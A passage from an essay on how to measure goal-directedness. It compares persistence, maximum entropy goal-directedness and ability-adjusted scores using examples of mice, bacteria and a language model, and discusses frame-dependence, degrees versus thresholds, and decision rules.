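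For choices between two options like these, the MEG per choice always ranks mice in the same order as the size of their persistence scores, but the ratios differ. The first mouse's persistence score is three times the third's, while its MEG per choice is nearly ten times the third's. Neither ratio is the correct one, so it makes no sense to say that the first mouse is three times, or ten times, as goal-directed as the third.

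Persistence and MEG can even rank mice in different orders when the mice have different numbers of options. Suppose a fifth mouse has four directions to choose from and takes the one that leads to the cheese 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. Its persistence is 0.2 and its MEG per choice is 0.054. A sixth mouse has two options and takes the right one 65 per cent of the time. Its persistence is higher (0.3), but its MEG is lower (0.046). Dividing each MEG by its maximum puts the sixth mouse ahead again, with 0.066 to the fifth mouse's 0.039.

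The fourth mouse differs from the first only in the last column. Both get the cheese equally often, but only the fourth does as well as its nose allows. No change of scale could turn persistence into the ability-adjusted score, because two mice with the same persistence can have different ability-adjusted scores. Persistence is a different concept, since it measures what the mouse's behaviour achieves rather than how fully the mouse uses its abilities.

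MEG can be on either side of this divide, depending on the model. The table assumes the modeller records where the cheese is. If the modeller instead records what the mouse smells, the fourth mouse's choices become completely predictable from its goal, and its MEG rises to the maximum of 0.69. Arghal and colleagues made a similar change when they judged a language model's moves by the map decoded from its internal activity as well as by the real grid.

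In their experiments, two measures also moved in opposite directions. On the grid with two equally short routes, adding a useless key to one of them raised the share of the model's moves that were optimal from 74.3 to 76.0 per cent, but lowered its success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. With only about 100 pairs of runs, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the key made the model more goal-directed by one measure and less so by the other.

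A single measure may not give a stable ranking either. On the second day of filming, the bacteria that Lee and McShea analysed had a persistence of 0.065 between positions 200 and 300 and 0.055 between 500 and 600. On the third day, when the chemical gradient was about 10 per cent different, the scores were 0.017 and 0.055. Over all three days they were almost equal, at 0.044 and 0.045. Someone who filmed on only one day might have reported a difference between the two ranges that was mostly noise.

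### What we classify before we measure

Someone has to decide what the system is, which events are its actions, which goals to test and what counts as chance. These decisions are classifications, and a score can't replace them because every score depends on them.

The boundary between a system and its surroundings matters more than usual when the system behaves randomly. Suppose a simulated mouse draws a random number between 0 and 1, and goes towards the cheese if the number is below 0.8 and away from it otherwise. If the random number generator is part of the mouse, the mouse has a random policy. If the generator is part of the surroundings, the mouse senses the number and responds deterministically. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy is uniquely optimal for some goal if and only if it is deterministic, so the mouse meets that standard only with the second boundary. Its MEG for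 cheese is 0.19 either way. But the second boundary also allows a stranger goal, which is to get cheese when the number is below 0.8 and avoid it otherwise. This goal predicts every move, so the mouse's MEG for it is 0.69.

Both measures depend on what counts as an action. Suppose a mouse always tries to go towards the cheese, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. If its action is the direction it chooses, its persistence is 1 and its MEG is 0.69. If its action is the move it actually makes, its persistence is 0.5 and its MEG is 0.13. An observer who sees only where the mouse ends up cannot tell a determined mouse on ice from a less determined one on carpet.

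The choice of goals can make a score trivial. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is, and a utility function gives 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right. Turning left is the only optimal action, so the predicted probability of turning left approaches 1 as the rationality parameter β increases. The mouse therefore gets the maximum score of 0.69, although its MEG for cheese is 0. If the utility function can reward different actions in different situations, any deterministic policy, including a clock's, gets the maximum score in the same way.

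It also works for random policies, with a different result. If we set the utility of each action in each situation to the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it, and set β = 1, the prediction gives every action its true probability, because exp(ln p) = p. No prediction can do better, so MEG becomes the difference between the entropy of a uniformly random policy and the entropy of the system's own policy. So if we allow every utility function, MEG measures only how predictable the system is. A mouse that turns left 80 per cent of the time for no reason scores 0.19, the same as one that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

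*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this result by letting us exclude goals about the system's own actions, but this can fail if the actions leave a record. A clock's hands show how often it has ticked, so a goal that specifies where the hands should be at each moment can reward every tick.

The chance baseline sets the zero of the scale. This zero is a convention, like that of the Celsius scale, but there is no single baseline that everyone uses. Suppose the first mouse could also have stayed where it was, but never did. A random mover would now approach the cheese only one time in three, so the mouse's persistence rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and its MEG from 0.19 to 0.46. A mouse that goes left or right at random, and also never stays put, rises from zero on both measures to a persistence of 0.25 and a MEG of 0.06. It now counts as slightly directed towards the cheese, although its behaviour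 hasn't changed.

### Is there an objective measure?

Some writers conclude from this kind of dependence that goal-directedness is not an objective property. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a general argument about agency, which they describe as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

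They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, the stick may be part of what acts or part of what the person acts on, depending on the activity. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their test for agents is relative to a choice of causal variables. The condition about goals depends on which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is optimal for a system whose reward is always zero.

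The last condition, adaptation, depends on which changes in behaviour count. A mouse that goes to whichever side the cheese is on adapts in the sense that its behaviour changes with its circumstances, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows. Sommerhoff's definition requires the first kind of adaptation, and Kenton and colleagues' test requires the second.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their examples make a good case that a yes-or-no verdict depends on choices, but are less convincing as evidence that these choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call them. For instance, MEG avoids the problem of the zero reward by giving every system a score of 0 for it. Abel and colleagues also mention that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing frames. If a good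 principle exists, observers who follow it cannot choose any frame they like.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more directly that there can be no objective measure. Besides objecting to MEG, they argue that looking inside a system does not help. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different means, so they may share no internal pattern. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow.

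Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly. But networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so raw weights are hard to compare even when the networks have learned the same task. Xu and Rivera's classifiers used internal activity instead of weights and did detect differences in training. The experiment therefore shows that raw weights are uninformative, but it does not show that networks contain no information about goals.

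A better reply to both papers is that a measure can depend on a choice and still be objective. Someone who walks forward along a train at 5 kilometres an hour may be moving at 105 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both speeds are objective, though they are measured relative to different things. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a mathematical account of agents, defends its measures in a similar way. They depend on what counts as outside the agent, how coarsely we describe the system and how far ahead we look. The paper treats these choices as part of specifying what we are measuring, and compares two systems only when the choices match.

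We can convert a speed relative to the train into one relative to the ground by adding the train's speed, but there is no general rule for converting the MEG of a mouse with two options into its MEG with three, or the score for its chosen direction into the score for its actual movement. We could make the second conversion for the icy mouse because we knew how slippery the floor was. The closest thing to a general rule is the theorem relating the MEG for a target to the MEG for intermediate variables, which gives only an inequality.

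Even without conversion rules, some comparisons come out the same under every reasonable choice of measure and options. If two mice have equally good noses, and one goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6, the first ranks higher by persistence, by MEG per choice and by the ability-adjusted score. It still ranks higher if we add the option of staying put. An observer could report such an ordering with confidence even if nobody knew which numbers were right, and leave the mice unranked when different choices give different orders.

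Rajcic and Søgaard would probably accept much of this. They don't consider the existing measures fundamentally misguided, and they are open to treating them as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They propose observing AI systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect particular goals. This avoids having to define a goal, but someone still has to decide which behaviour to record. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real use.

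### Degrees and dimensions

Lee and McShea believe their results count against treating goal-directedness as all-or-none. The person's persistence varied with distance from the heat source, and the bacteria's plasticity varied along the channel. They also cite everyday experience, in which sunflowers tracking the sun and moths flying towards a light seem to respond by degrees. They call this evidence "impressionistic" but consider it strong.

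The measurements are weaker evidence that goal-directedness comes in degrees than they seem. Persistence is measured as a share of moves, which can take many values between 0 and 1, so it would have varied by degree even if goal-directedness were all-or-none. A thermostat is either connected to its heater or not, but how steady it keeps the room's temperature varies with the weather and the size of the heater. Similarly, a person might either be looking for the heat source or not, and be better at finding it when close. Someone who held this view could accept all of Lee and McShea's numbers and say that they measure performance rather than goal-directedness.

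Lee and McShea's stated aims fit this reading better than their conclusion does. They write that their scores alone do not define or identify a goal-directed system, and that they are not looking for a cut-off. A study of systems that everyone already counts as goal-directed can show how those systems differ, but not whether a sharp boundary surrounds them. That would require scoring many doubtful cases too. If the scores fell into two separate groups, they would suggest a natural threshold, while an even spread would suggest that any threshold is a convention. But persistence alone could not set the boundary, because the marble in syrup would be in the top group.

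Their claim that goal-directedness has several dimensions raises a different problem for replacing the yes-or-no question with a number. If persistence and plasticity are separate, one system is clearly more goal-directed than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Otherwise the answer depends on how we weight them, and the concept of goal-directedness does not determine the weights. The bacteria scored about 0.04 for persistence and 0.71 for plasticity, while the person, two to three units from the heat source, scored 0.39 for persistence and 0.18 for overall plasticity. If the two tasks had been comparable, a weighted average would have put the person ahead only if persistence had more than about 60 per cent of the weight.

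Lee and McShea also don't think the list of dimensions is complete. They suggest adding one for how consistently a system persists over time. Blood clotting suggests another. Hill and colleagues stress that a goal-directed activity has to happen when the organism needs it and not at other times. Blood that clotted everywhere would close every wound but kill the patient, and a score that counted only closed wounds would miss that harm.

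Lee and McShea liken goal-directedness to biological fitness, which depends on both the organism and its environment, so they consider it meaningless to compare systems that differ greatly in both. For example, a person immersed in the bacteria's chemical gradient would mainly be at risk of drowning. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly rejects a single measure of agency for all purposes, though it calls for a quantitative theory because we could not otherwise tell whether an attack had reduced an agent's agency. Whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer, for instance, depends on whether the problem is medical or legal.

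We can still compare a system with itself. A biologist can ask whether a bacterium becomes less persistent when the gradient weakens, even without knowing how its persistence compares with a dog's. Temperature was similarly useful, since a doctor with an unmarked thermometer could still tell that a patient's fever had risen overnight.

### When a decision needs a threshold

A graded measure can also be combined with a yes-or-no criterion. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements for a system to count as an agent, and allows degrees of agency above that minimum, which it calls "a floor, not a score". This would exclude the marble if it lacked one of the elements, and would still let us compare a bacterium with a torpedo. But the elements may be present only as "partial structures", so someone still has to draw a yes-or-no line for each element by deciding how partial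 it can be before it counts as missing.

People can make practical decisions without a threshold for goal-directedness, even though such decisions often seem to need one. Suppose a ship's crew detect an object in the water and must decide whether to launch a noisy decoy. A decoy costs 1 million pounds and a hit would cost 50 million. If the decoy would reduce the probability of a hit from 0.3 to 0.1, it would save 0.2 × 50 = 10 million on average, so they should launch it. If the object is drifting, the decoy would make no difference, so they should keep it. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.02, which depends on the costs and not on the meaning of "goal-directed". A crew with only one decoy left might reasonably require a much larger reduction. Either crew needs to know how much the object's path depends on sound, which is a matter of degree.

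Rules that many people apply are different, because a court or regulator can't work out the consequences afresh in every case. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI systems, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that turns degrees into levels for this reason. They base their concept of intentionality partly on American case law and divide it into five aspects, including purpose. A system with no representation of a goal is at level 0 for purpose. One that can restate its goal but is easily redirected is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context or for a short time is at level 2. The levels serve as thresholds for managing risk, and whoever sets a threshold has to justify the choice of level by its consequences.

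The threshold may also be a maximum. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* points out that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A company might therefore want a system to put some effort into its task but not use every available means. The ability-adjusted score would be of limited use here, because it measures how fully a system uses its abilities, not which means it would use.

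To exclude systems whose bias is too weak to matter, we would need a threshold on MEG per choice, and we would have to observe enough choices to estimate it. A threshold on total MEG wouldn't exclude them, because the total can grow with each choice. If the threshold were a total of 1 nat, the seeker on the number line, whose steps add only 0.0008 nats each, would pass after about 1,250 steps, while the mouse that always finds the cheese would fail after one choice and pass after two. Passing would mean that we had seen enough to take the possibility of a bias seriously.
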